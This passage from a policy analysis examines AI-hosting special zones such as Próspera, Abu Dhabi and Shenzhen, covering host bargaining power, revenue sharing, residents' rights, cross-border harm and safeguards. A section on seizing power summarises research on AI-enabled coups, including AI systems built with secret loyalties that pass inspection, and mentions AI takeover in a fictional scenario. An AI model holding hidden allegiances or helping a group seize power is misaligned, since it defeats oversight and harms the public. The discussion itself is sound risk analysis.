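| Shenzhen | Deployment site | China's central government | Chinese grid; Chinese and imported chips; Chinese state | Central government | No, though it closed or merged most of the country's lesser industrial parks by the end of 2006 |
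| Dubai's DIFC | Legal domicile, with plans to be a deployment site | UAE federation and Dubai's ruler | Dubai's utility; American chips; Emirati police and armed forces | The ruler or the federation | No, though the ruler abolished its arbitration institute in 2021 |
| Abu Dhabi campus | Compute site | No separate law, but Washington exempts named chip buyers from licences | Emirati power plants; American chips; Emirati forces, with American troops nearby | The UAE; Washington can stop new chips | No, though Iran has threatened to attack it |
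| Próspera | Legal domicile | Honduran Congress and a national committee | Local utility; no large stock of chips; Honduran state | Honduran government | Yes. Congress repealed its law and the Supreme Court annulled it, but the zone still operates |
| Delaware's proposed AI companies | Legal domicile | State legislature, if it passes the bill | Cloud companies, wherever the agent runs; American state | Delaware officials; Congress could limit the scheme | Not yet, but a House committee chairman has begun an inquiry |
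| Network School in Malaysia | Small deployment site at most | Nobody | Local grid; laptops and rented servers; Malaysian state | Local, state or national government | Yes. The city council closed it in July 2026 |
| Japan's robot zones | Deployment site | National government, at a local government's request | Japanese grid; ordinary suppliers; Japanese state | National government | Apparently not, though a review can end an exemption |
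| *AI 2027*'s zones (fiction) | Deployment site | American and Chinese governments | Increasingly the zones' own factories; the two armed forces | The two governments, until AI takes over in the race ending | Most of the public wants AI to stop in the slowdown ending, without success |

None of the real places can defend itself, and only Shenzhen has much of a chip industry. A host state that wants to close a zone can therefore usually do so without force, by revoking a licence, refusing visas or cutting off the electricity.

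Broad powers have not made zones more likely to last. Próspera received the widest powers of any real zone in the table, and Honduras's Congress took them away within a few years. Japan's robot zones received a few narrow exemptions, which seem to have met no opposition. Shenzhen and the DIFC have lasted because the people who could close them benefited from them.

Elections may explain part of this pattern. Voters in China and Dubai cannot replace their governments with opponents of the zones. In Honduras, the ZEDEs were a central issue in the 2021 and 2025 election campaigns, according to Tercera Información. Japan also has competitive elections, but campaigning against driverless tractors would win a party few votes there. Eight cases are too few to separate the effect of elections from that of shared profits.

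### Vernon's obsolescing bargain

In the early 1970s the Harvard economist Raymond Vernon offered an explanation for why foreign mining and oil companies kept losing favourable contracts. Before a company builds a mine, it can choose among several countries, so governments compete by offering low taxes. Once the mine is built, the company cannot take the shafts and railways away. Suppose a mine costs $1 billion to build and earns $200 million a year after running costs. After spending the $1 billion, the company is better off paying a tax of $190 million a year than abandoning the mine. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain, because the original terms go out of date once the investment is in place.

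Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) say the company's assets become hostages, and note that scholars first used the model to explain the nationalisations of the 1970s. Hajzler (2011) reports in *Resource Based FDI and Expropriation in Developing Economies* that governments have seized foreign mines and oil fields more often than those industries' share of investment would suggest. The model worked much less well in manufacturing. A likely reason is that a seized car plant is worth little without its parent company's designs, parts and dealers.

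Próspera fits Vernon's theory only partly. As the theory predicts, Honduras turned against the zone after the company had bought land and put up buildings. But the theory also predicts that the government would keep the zone open and demand more tax from it. Castro's government instead tried to abolish it, largely because Castro had promised voters she would.

Network School fits Vernon's logic less well, because it had hardly any fixed capital and the council closed it anyway. CNA's *What Network School’s closure tells foreign investors about doing business in Malaysia* (2026) suggested that the closure could scare start-ups but was unlikely to worry technology giants. By Vernon's logic, the giants should worry more, since they cannot move their data centres. They may feel safe because Malaysia would lose much more by driving them out.

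In Abu Dhabi the bargain is almost reversed. The Emirati side is putting up the buildings and power plants, which cannot move, and American companies will use many of the chips, which wear out quickly. Because the chips will need replacing, Washington can press G42 to become an American company.

The short life of chips explains much of the difference. Suppose a data centre holds $20 billion of chips that lose their value evenly over five years. A government that seized them after three years would get chips worth $8 billion, and two years later it would have almost nothing unless someone sold it more chips. A seized copper mine, by contrast, may hold ore for decades. This also casts doubt on Carnegie Endowment's (2026) argument that the countries hosting the build-out will shape who controls AI and how people use it. Hosting probably gives a country some influence, but much less if another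 government controls the next shipment of chips.

### Which way AI moves the bargain

The owner of a finished data centre is still exposed to local taxes and rules, in the United States as well as in poor countries. Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas* reports that some American governors are turning to new taxes on the energy that data centres use. A company that has just spent billions on a building will usually pay such a tax rather than leave.

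Resistance can also come before construction, when the company can still go elsewhere. BasisPoint Insight's *The Cost of Not Building Data Centers* (2026) puts the value of American projects cancelled after local opposition at $85 billion or more over three years, and reports that in July New York became the first state to enact a data centre moratorium. Each refusal improves the bargaining position of governments that still want data centres, such as those in the Gulf.

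A company can move the work done in a data centre more easily than the building. Brookings points out that training runs, in which a company creates or improves a model, depend far less on location than other AI work. If a host raised taxes sharply, the company could train its next model in another country and use the old site for less valuable tasks. Software companies can leave even more easily.

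Automation could weaken the host's position even if the machines stay in the country. A government that seizes a copper mine can hire engineers to run it, but if it seizes an automated factory whose software runs on servers abroad, the owner can stop the machines by cutting the connection. The host could install other software, perhaps an AI model that anyone may download, but adapting it to the machines would take time.

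Treaties can also protect the investor. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, advises that some treaties let a foreign investor bring a claim over a data centre's permits, leases, loans or access to the electricity grid, depending on the treaty's wording and the investor's nationality. A host state that later tried to get more from the site might therefore face a case like Próspera's.

When a few poor countries sign such treaties, they can "tip" the rest into signing and leave all of them worse off than if none had signed, as Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal describe in *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries*. If one country guarantees its rules for 50 years, an investor may avoid its neighbour until the neighbour offers the same. Once both have done so, neither has an advantage, and both have given up the power to change their terms. The same could happen with tax holidays for AI zones.

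### Hirschman's linkages

A host can have the stronger position and still gain little, because the business in the zone may have few connections with the country around it. The economist Albert Hirschman called these connections linkages. Backward linkages are with suppliers, such as a local firm that makes pit props for a mine, and forward linkages are with businesses that use the product, such as a smelter. Workers and owners create a consumption linkage when they spend their income locally, and a government creates a fiscal linkage when it taxes the business and spends the money well.

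These four linkages help explain why some exports enriched a region and others did not. A sugar plantation typically imported its machinery, paid its workers very little or enslaved them, and sent its profits abroad. Coffee in the Colombian region of Antioquia grew on many small farms, whose owners bought cloth and tools from nearby workshops. Mines usually had weak links with local suppliers and customers, so most of the benefit had to come through the government. Botswana benefited from diamonds because its government took a large share of the income and spent much of it on roads, schools and clinics.

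Poor countries find the first two linkages hard to create. *Extractive industries*, a 2024 working paper on whether mining and oil can transform economies, attributes this to undiversified economies, scarce technical skills and small informal businesses. It adds that closer links depend on education and innovative local firms, which take a long time to develop. A government that opens a data centre next to a town without engineers would also find these linkages hard to create.

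Shenzhen had all four linkages. Its factories bought from local suppliers, sold parts to one another, and paid taxes and the wages of millions of workers. Network School had a smaller version of one of these linkages. Residents of Forest City told CNA that the school had been good for local businesses, presumably because its members bought meals and haircuts. But those businesses did not have enough influence to keep it open. According to Kemelova, Srinivasan has expressed interest in working with universities and start-ups in Kazakhstan, and doing so could create deeper links.

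AI weakens the consumption linkage most, since robots don't rent flats or buy meals. Backward linkages shrink to construction, electricity, cooling and repairs, unless the country can make chips or robots. The forward linkage could reach much more of the host economy than a copper mine's does, because almost every business can use AI and very few need ore. But customers far away can use a data centre's product almost as easily. Most of the host's gain from an automated zone would therefore have to come through the fiscal linkage, as it did with mines.

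### How much the host loses when wages disappear

A hypothetical factory zone produces goods worth 100 units of currency a year and pays 40 in local wages and 5 in tax, so the host country receives 45. An automated zone with the same output and tax pays only 2 in wages, so the host country receives 7.

| Zone | Local wages | Tax | Host receives | Left for other costs and profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
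| Factory zone | 40 | 5 | 45 | 55 |
| Automated zone, same tax | 2 | 5 | 7 | 93 |
| Automated zone, matching tax | 2 | 43 | 45 | 55 |

A tax of 43 would leave the automated zone's owner with the same 55 that the factory owner had. The owner could afford the tax if robots, electricity and materials cost 45, which would leave a profit of 10. If they cost 60, the zone would lose money and close.

The example overstates the loss somewhat, because most factory workers would have earned something elsewhere. If they could have earned 25 of the 40 in other jobs, the factory zone adds only 15 in wages and 5 in tax, or 20 in total. By the same reasoning, wages in the automated zone add 0.75, so matching the factory zone would still take a tax of 19.25, almost four times the original rate.

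A host that accepts a low rate is relying on very fast growth to make up the difference. At 7 percent of output, the host would receive 45 once the automated zone had grown to 6.4 times its original size. That would take 2.7 years if the zone doubled every year, but more than 13 years if it doubled every five years.

Próspera's terms would make an automated zone a bad bet for Honduras. They gave the national government at most 0.9 percent of the zone's output, so if an automated zone paid 2 percent in wages, Honduras would receive at most 2.9 percent. The zone would have to grow to more than 15 times its original size before Honduras received the equivalent of 45 percent of its original output, and a stability guarantee would make the tax terms very hard to change in the meantime.

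### Ways to share a zone's gains

Taxes are the simplest remedy, but a tax on profit is easy to avoid. A company can charge its zone subsidiary high fees for using its models and so report the profit in another country. Electricity is much easier to measure. A one-gigawatt data centre running at full power uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour would raise about $88 million. That would be useful to a small country, but it is only about 0.3 percent of what Stargate UAE will cost to build. A site that earns billions might be able to afford a much higher tax, but that could discourage companies from building the next site there.

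An equity stake lets the host share in success without guessing the right tax rate in advance. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares governments' efforts to control AI with the earlier struggle for national control of oil. Saudi Arabia bought Aramco from its American owners in stages, beginning with a quarter of the company in 1973. An oil field keeps its value under a new owner, but an AI company can lose its staff, its chip supply and its best models, so a minority stake is probably safer for the host than a takeover. The stake has to be in the company that keeps the profits, because shares in a local subsidiary that only owns the building may pay very little.

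An enclave could reserve computing power for the host state instead of paying it money. A 5 percent share of a 200-megawatt site would be 10 megawatts, enough to run about 6,700 chips at 1.5 kilowatts each. Universities and hospitals could use some of the chips, and the government could rent out the rest. The contract should give the host a share of whatever chips the site is running at any given time, because 6,700 chips from 2026 would be worth little by 2032. This arrangement is a poor choice for a country with few people who can use the chips and no easy way to rent them out.

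Cheap AI services would reach more people. A zone could give a million residents outside its boundary $10 of AI use a month, worth $120 million a year at retail prices, and providing it would cost less if the zone had spare capacity. Clinics could use it to translate records, and farmers to diagnose crop diseases. People can already buy AI from companies abroad, so the benefit is the money they save plus the value of any use they would not otherwise have bought. If clinics came to depend on the service, the zone would also gain leverage over the host state.

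A sensible agreement would probably combine a modest tax on electricity, which raises money even in bad years, with either shares or a tax whose rate rises as the zone grows. For instance, the host might take 5 percent of output until the zone reached 1 percent of the national economy, and 15 percent above that. Investors would still get a stability guarantee, but it would cover the formula instead of one low rate. They would lose nothing if the zone stayed small, and a later government would have less reason to break the contract if it grew enormously. The host has to secure these terms before the zone opens, while the investor still wants its permission.

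The government should also pay some of the money directly to residents each year, as Alaska does with its oil fund. This gives voters a personal reason to keep the zone open, whereas taxes that go into the national budget win it little support.

### Instrument, exception or rival

Some zones are instruments of the state. Officials set them up for their own purposes, control the resources the zones need, and can change the rules without much resistance. Shenzhen was such a zone, and Japan's robot zones are too. The Abu Dhabi campus is an instrument of two states whose aims differ somewhat. A zone is most likely to be an instrument of the state when the host supplies the land and electricity, the host's leaders or voters share the profits, and the host wants to learn from the zone or use its products.

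Honduras now tolerates Próspera as an exception. In September, *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (Cruz, 2026) still described the country's special zones as legally void, but the government has not shut this one. A government is likely to tolerate a zone while it is small, officials disagree about it, and closing it would be more trouble than leaving it alone. Toleration can end suddenly if the zone becomes a political embarrassment, as happened to Network School. Operators who want their zone to stay tolerated have a reason to keep it small and quiet, which does not suit a founder who wants diplomatic recognition.

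A zone becomes a rival when it can do without its host and the host can no longer close it without unacceptable losses. It would need electricity of its own or from several outside suppliers, a steady supply of chips, its own defence or a foreign protector, and aims that conflict with the host's. No real zone in the table is close to meeting these conditions. The zones in the race ending of *AI 2027* become rivals of a kind, but the danger comes from the AI that runs them, not from their separate territory.

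A host state would find it hard to keep tolerating a zone that grew fast. Suppose a zone produces 1 percent of the national economy and officials expect it to produce half within ten years. They can regulate it easily now and may be unable to later. The founders could promise never to use their wealth against the host, but nobody could force them to keep that promise once they had it. The host therefore has a reason to take control early, even if the founders are sincere. Giving the host a growing share of the profits or a permanent seat on the zone's board would weaken that reason more than a promise would.

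### What a much richer zone could buy

Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal point out that investors who fear a host will change its terms have a reason to influence its politics. A rich zone could do much of this legally by hiring the country's best lawyers, financing newspapers and research institutes, building schools in important constituencies, and employing former ministers. In a country like Honduras, whose economy produces about $40 billion a year, even $50 million spent this way could have a large effect.

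It could also seek help from abroad. Próspera already has rich backers, including venture capital funds led by people such as Peter Thiel and Sam Altman, according to Tercera Información. While Castro was in office, the US State Department warned that the government's policies could discourage foreign investment. Inside Climate News' *In Honduras, Libertarians and Legal Claims Threaten to Bankrupt a Nation* reports that many people read the warning as support for the company. After the Supreme Court's ruling, María Elvira Salazar, a Republican congresswoman from Florida, warned Honduras to be careful about expropriating the zones and added, "In January there will be a new Sheriff in town!" Foreign Policy In Focus' *Crypto Bros Are Trying to Bankrupt Honduras for Scuttling Their Private Cities*, which is critical of the zones, quotes her message.

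Such pressure did not persuade Honduras to restore the law, and Malaysia kept Network School closed after Washington summoned the Malaysian ambassador. A zone that supplied the United States with a large amount of AI might get much firmer support, but it would then depend on American politics as well as the host's.

Supplying AI to its host would give a zone another source of influence. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* defines AI coercion as using or withholding AI systems, networks and hardware to influence another nation. A zone could do the same to its host if hospitals, tax offices and the electricity grid relied on the zone's models. The host could protect itself by keeping a second supplier and practising the switch to it.

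Physical security is harder to buy. A zone with an annual output of $10 billion could spend 5 percent of it, or $500 million, on defence, roughly what Honduras spends on its armed forces. But the host would probably regard a private army as a rebellion, and most governments that export missiles or air-defence systems sell them only to other governments. The zone could pay for guards, cameras, stronger buildings and perhaps unarmed drones. It would have to pay the host for any heavier defence or find a foreign protector, whose enemies might then attack the zone too.

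## Governance risks to residents, host countries and outsiders

A host state can negotiate good financial terms for a zone that is still dangerous. A tax or profit share divides the zone's income, but it doesn't give residents a vote or protect a hospital abroad from an AI agent running in the zone.

In *Crack-Up Capitalism* (2023), the historian Quinn Slobodian describes a wider danger to nation states, which he calls perforation. He argues that zones let investors escape taxes and voters while the borders on the map stay the same, and he thinks many of the zones' promoters want this. Defenders see a chance to try better rules on people who volunteer for them. *Beyond Freeports* (Kichanova, 2025), a paper for a British free-market think tank, argues that self-governing cities should compete so that the rest of the country can copy whatever works. Kichanova works for the Free Cities Foundation,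 which promotes such cities, and discloses that she once worked for the architects of Próspera's homes.

### Competition to weaken AI safety rules

A zone's operator usually earns more when more companies move in. If one zone requires outside tests of AI systems and another doesn't, a company that dislikes tests will choose the second, which gives the first zone's operator a reason to drop the requirement. This can happen even if nobody involved wants unsafe AI.

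Privacy law offers a partial precedent. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish regulator leads privacy enforcement against them for the whole European Union. It has fined Meta and TikTok hundreds of millions of euros, but the cases took years. An article in ProMarket, an online publication on competition policy, argued that the companies captured the regulator and so blocked enforcement, which is too strong given those fines. Lancieri's *AI regulation* studies how companies and countries could use differences between AI rules in the same way.

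The companies that train the most capable models would find it very hard to move to a zone. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that a company trying to escape American control would have to take its chips, staff, money and models with it, because an American cloud provider would still have to obey American orders. Moving chips abroad counts as an export even if the owner stays the same, so the president could forbid it without asking Congress. The president could also use an emergency-powers law to freeze the company's foreign transactions. Smuggling the chips out would be hard because a leading developer would need to move millions of them, and smugglers typically move a few thousand at a time.

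Leaving its chips behind would hardly help a leading AI developer move abroad. The US government could press manufacturers not to sell it new ones, and any bank that does business in the United States would have to avoid the company. The developer therefore can't credibly threaten to leave for Próspera or Dubai, though an official who doesn't know this might still give in. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act, but he withdrew the threat within days.

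Redwood Research's argument covers American companies that leave against their government's wishes, but not a data centre that the US government has approved, such as the one in Abu Dhabi, or a start-up that adapts a model anyone can download. Such a start-up needs few chips and can register wherever officials scrutinise companies least.

Zones are more likely to compete for businesses that adapt AI than for those that create it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses game theory to study rules for the two groups. A weak safety standard that binds only the adapters can backfire and reduce safety, perhaps because the creator does less safety work when the law requires its customers to do some. Suitable standards for both groups can leave both better off than no regulation. The result is theoretical, but it is relevant to most zones because they have no creator of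 a leading model based in them and so can regulate only the adapters.

Defenders can reply that good rules also attract business, as the DIFC's courts do. Abiri (2025), a critic of deregulation, supports this point in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, arguing that investment flows towards regulated markets because clear rules reduce uncertainty. Abiri also doubts that weaker rules can produce a lasting lead, since the performance gap between American and Chinese AI fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. There is little evidence so far that zones undercut each other on AI safety, though this may be because few had AI safety rules to weaken.

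Governments can limit this competition by tying rules to the company or its customers instead of its location. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating large AI developers as companies, so that moving a laboratory to a zone would not exempt a developer from the rules. The EU's AI Act already covers foreign developers that sell their models in the EU.

### Residents who can leave but not vote

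In 1956 the economist Charles Tiebout described how families could choose among towns with different taxes and services by moving to the one they liked best, so that badly run towns would lose residents. Defenders of private cities rely on the same idea. Kristian Niemietz, in a foreword to Kichanova's paper, points out that Disneyland and Gatwick Airport aren't democracies but respond to customers because they need the customers' money. He expects some private cities to offer elections if people value them.

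Tiebout explicitly assumed that people can move freely and know what each town offers, that nobody has to live near a job, and that no town's actions affect its neighbours. An indebted construction worker in Dubai can't move freely, and the villagers of Crawfish Rock live next to a zone they never chose.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave. His example was the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad partly because their most demanding customers had switched to lorries. In a badly run zone, engineers with savings would probably leave first, and the operator would then hear fewer complaints.

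In *Your Next Government?* (2018), Tom Bell, a law professor who has worked on Freedom Cities, argues that consent comes in degrees, and that someone who signs a contract with a city has consented more clearly than someone who was merely born in a country. This is fair for new arrivals but less convincing for their children, or for a resident who signed when the zone was a few apartment blocks and now lives beside a robot factory.

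Residents' freedom to leave influences an operator only if their departure harms it. Kichanova defends the company towns of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries roughly on the grounds that workers could leave, citing research that American mining companies had to pay competitive wages because miners could work elsewhere. But the companies faced that pressure because they needed miners. The table below compares two hypothetical zones that each cut residents' rights and then lose half their residents.

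| | Zone that depends on residents | Automated zone |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly income from residents | $100 million | $20 million |
| Yearly income from machines and companies | $20 million | $200 million |
| Income lost if half the residents leave | $50 million | $10 million |
| Share of total income lost | 42% | 4.5% |

The automated zone's operator might even benefit from having fewer people to serve. Automation would also make strikes much less effective. Oil states are a worrying precedent, since governments funded by oil have often faced less pressure to share power than those funded by taxes, although researchers disagree about how strong this effect is.

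In 2021 the United Nations human rights office in Honduras warned that the ZEDE system could endanger basic rights, including the right of Indigenous and Afro-Honduran communities to be consulted. Kichanova writes that only nine articles of the constitution fully apply in a ZEDE, but argues that Próspera's own bill of rights promises residents at least as much liberty as the US Constitution guarantees. Once the population reaches 1,000, residents can propose changes to the charter by referendum. Kichanova concludes that they have broader democratic rights than most Hondurans. That is doubtful while the company can block the council's decisions, and the zone may not reach 1,000 residents for years because so many of its members are e-residents.

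Niemietz also welcomes the failure of some private cities, because a market without bankruptcies would be suspicious. But leaving a failed city is harder than finding another restaurant when one closes, because a family may have put its savings into a flat. The developer of Lavasa, an Indian hill city that Kichanova praises, entered insolvency proceedings in 2018, and home buyers waited years for an outcome.

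Bell's remedy is "double democracy". Owners run the city by voting their shares, while residents, with one vote each, can strike down its rules. This would suit an automated zone better than relying on the threat that residents will leave, because a veto works whether or not the operator needs their labour. Residents would also need a secure right to stay, or the operator could evict those who used their veto.

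### Seizing power inside a zone or from one

People who try to seize a country by force usually need help from soldiers and officials, who can refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper for the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of people who might have refused. They are mainly concerned about three developments:

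- **Personal loyalty.** A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the leader instead of the law.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone could build a hidden allegiance into AI systems that pass inspection and later enter the government or armed forces.
- **Exclusive access.** A small group could keep to itself AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, weapons design or cyberattacks.

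A leader could do the first of these more easily in a zone than in a country. One company may own the servers, cameras and electronic locks, and perhaps hold the keys to robot police like Srinivasan's, with no independent court or rival agency to stop it. In a zone of a few thousand people, a takeover might not need violence, because the operator could cancel its opponents' accounts and door passes.

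Using a zone as a base to seize the host country would be much harder, but Honduras has a precedent that did not involve AI. In the winter of 1910–11, the American banana importer Samuel Zemurray financed an armed expedition by a former president, Manuel Bonilla. The expedition took Roatán, where Próspera now stands, and then La Ceiba. Bonilla returned to the presidency and gave Zemurray's business generous concessions.

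Zemurray needed a ship, mercenaries and a politician with a following, but a modern plotter might need fewer people. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington think tank, notes that Anthropic's Mythos model could reportedly find thousands of software flaws without human help. The forum post *mythos and ai enabled coups* argues that, as such abilities spread, a smaller group could disrupt a country's digital infrastructure at a critical moment. Disrupting a country is much easier than ruling it, though, because a group that shuts down the electricity grid still has to get the army, the tax office and the public to obey it.

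Supporters of zones can argue that dividing power among many small jurisdictions makes it harder for anyone to seize all of it. A zone can also shelter people from a government that turns on them, as Hong Kong did for many who fled mainland China. And no existing zone has both an army and a leading AI laboratory. The more immediate danger is probably that AI will help existing rulers stay in power. In Abu Dhabi, the ruling family, which voters cannot remove, already commands the security forces and controls the main AI company.

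Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, and to let outsiders test it for secret loyalties. They also want several institutions to have access to the most capable systems. A host state could also require that the national police command any security robots in a zone, and that no single person or company control all access to the zone's AI systems.

### Harm that crosses the border

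In May 2000 a computer worm called ILOVEYOU spread from the Philippines to millions of computers around the world and, by common estimates, did billions of dollars of damage. Investigators traced it to a former student in Manila, but prosecutors dropped the charges because the country had no law against releasing such software. Legislators passed such a law the next month, but it didn't apply retroactively.

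A zone with few rules for AI agents could leave people harmed in other countries with little compensation. Even if they could sue, a zone company with few assets could pay only a tiny share of a large loss. Biological research could do more harm, since an organism that escaped from a poorly supervised laboratory might kill people far from the zone.

International law may require a host country to pay part of the compensation when a company in its zone causes harm abroad. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a private smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged farms across the border in Washington state. An arbitration tribunal made Canada pay, and ruled in 1941 that no state may let people use its territory to cause serious injury of this kind in another. By the same reasoning, another country could seek compensation from Honduras for harm done by an AI company on Roatán, especially if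 Honduran officials had known of the danger. If the claim succeeded, Honduras would have to pay even though it had collected very little tax from the company.

Private developers can also neglect local harms. Gurugram, a city near Delhi built by competing companies, had no citywide sewer system, and some of the sewage ended up on open land and in rivers, according to a study by Shruti Rajagopalan and Alex Tabarrok. Each developer could serve its own customers well and still pass the waste on to others. Kichanova cites the same study but calls Gurugram an inspiring example of a city built this way.

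Defenders answer that a small trial with willing participants is safer than changing the rules for a whole country. Bell makes this case for Freedom Cities, and Kichanova wants to test new rules in a few cities before anyone copies them. The charter cities Lutter proposes would also stay under national criminal law. These are good arguments for many trials, but their strength depends on how far the harm can spread.

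| Trial in a zone | Who bears most of the risk | Does the zone's small size limit the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI doctor for adults who sign up | The patients | Mostly |
| Delivery robots on a few streets | Pedestrians, who may not have agreed | Mostly |
| AI agents that trade or send messages worldwide | People anywhere | Hardly at all |
| AI that finds flaws in widely used software | People anywhere | Not if someone copies or misuses it |
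| AI-designed organisms | People anywhere | Not if one escapes |

The host country could let the zone relax rules only where the harm is likely to stay local and the people at risk have agreed. It should keep its ordinary rules for everything else, along with the power to stop a trial immediately. It would also need agreements with other countries on sharing evidence and extraditing suspects, because a zone usually can't make such agreements itself.

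### Stability guarantees and yearly changes in AI

Honduras signed Próspera's stability agreement in 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If the company is right that the agreement runs for 50 years, it will last until about 2071. Rules fixed for decades may suit a port, but a government may need to change its AI rules every year.

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, changed considerably before the governor signed it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable reasoning model. CSIS thinks the release probably led New York's legislators to write special terms for "distilled" models, which learn from the outputs of larger ones. But other methods could produce small, dangerous models too, and those terms would miss them. The final version, signed in December 2025, left distillation out. If the earlier terms had been part of a 50-year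 guarantee, New York might have had to pay to change them.

Such a guarantee also limits only the host country. Próspera's council could relax the zone's own rules as AI becomes more capable, but Honduras could not tighten them without risking a legal claim.

*The Corporate Assault on Honduras* (Ghiotto, Moore and colleagues, 2024), a report for campaign groups that oppose the zones, argues that investors' claims deter governments from regulating. It says that Próspera's original claim was almost three times Honduras's public investment plan for 2024. By that comparison, the reduced claim of $1.63 billion is still nearly half the plan. A finance minister would certainly take a claim of that size seriously, but it did not prevent a court from ruling against the ZEDE system.

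Investors can point out that treaties leave some room for new safety rules. Under CAFTA-DR, a rule that applies to everyone and protects public health, safety or the environment doesn't normally count as expropriation. A national AI safety law might well qualify. However, a separate stability contract may have no such exception, and an investor can also bring claims on grounds other than expropriation.

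Kichanova calls the investors' side of this problem a catch-22. Countries with weak institutions give founders room to experiment but can't promise stability, while countries with strong institutions offer stability but little room to experiment.

A guarantee can include a "freezing" clause, which exempts a project from new laws, or an "economic equilibrium" clause, which makes the project obey them but requires the state to compensate it for the resulting losses. Even an equilibrium clause could stop a poor country from passing an expensive safety rule. Under UN principles on investment contracts published in 2011, neither kind of clause should hinder good-faith, non-discriminatory laws that a state needs to meet its human-rights obligations. A host could therefore guarantee a zone's tax formula for decades but leave AI safety rules out of the guarantee and review them publicly every year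 or two.

### Safeguards that exist today

The most useful safeguard would be a host-country law on catastrophic AI risk that no zone can waive. No country appears to have written one specifically for zones, but such a law could build on those of several American states. California and New York passed theirs in 2025, and Illinois's governor signed another on 6 July 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

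Under these laws, developers must publish plans for preventing catastrophes, defined roughly as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They must also report serious incidents, within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. But the California and New York laws cover only developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue and models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. A start-up in a zone would fall well below both thresholds. The EU's AI Office can also designate smaller models as a systemic risk, and a similar power would suit a country with many small AI companies.

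Congress may replace the state AI laws. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a House draft that would override them for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override them, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. A federal law is especially important for Freedom Cities, because state AI laws would not apply there.

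Legislators disagree most about outside audits. The Illinois law requires one every year (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). CSIS reports that California and New York removed similar requirements before their bills became law. The EU's voluntary code of practice asks for outside evaluators unless a model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer can't find suitable experts. In a zone, the auditor should report to the host state, since an operator that chose and paid its own auditor could replace a strict one.

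Insurance has worked better for familiar dangers. American nuclear operators must insure each reactor and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, but no government appears to require leading AI developers to insure against a catastrophe. Insurance would help compensate victims of a cyberattack but could not make up for a pandemic.

Foreign suppliers can enforce their conditions more easily than most host countries can. The United States already controls chip exports. In June 2026, according to CSIS, it also issued an export-control directive that blocked people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, two of Anthropic's most capable models. Cutting off a model takes effect at once, unlike a ban on new chips. But the United States uses these controls for its own security, and a zone could obey every condition and still treat its residents badly.

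| Safeguard | Where it exists in early December 2026 | Main weakness for zones |
|---|---|---|
| Law on catastrophic AI risk | California, New York and Illinois; the EU has broader rules | Nobody has written one specifically to stop zones from waiving it |
| Outside audit | Required by the Illinois law; in the EU's voluntary code, with exceptions | Covers only the largest developers or those that sign the code |
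| Compulsory insurance | Próspera, for companies in regulated industries | Policy limits may be far below the damage |
| Chip-export conditions | American rules for the UAE and other countries | They protect American interests, and existing chips keep working |
| Review clauses | Japan's special zones; yearly updates of developers' safety plans under American state laws | Long stability guarantees may prevent the host from acting on a review |
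| Elected council | Próspera, for five of nine seats | The company's appointees can block decisions, and neighbours have no vote |

A host with few AI experts can still adopt some of these safeguards cheaply. It can write into the zone's founding law that national rules on cyberattacks, dangerous biology and catastrophic AI risk always apply, and that the host may suspend a dangerous system without owing compensation. It could also require companies to hand over the audits and incident reports they already prepare for Illinois or the EU. Smaller companies would need local checks, which the zone's operator could pay for through a fee to the host. The host should settle these terms before it signs a stability guarantee, because adding them later could lead to the kind of claim Honduras now faces.
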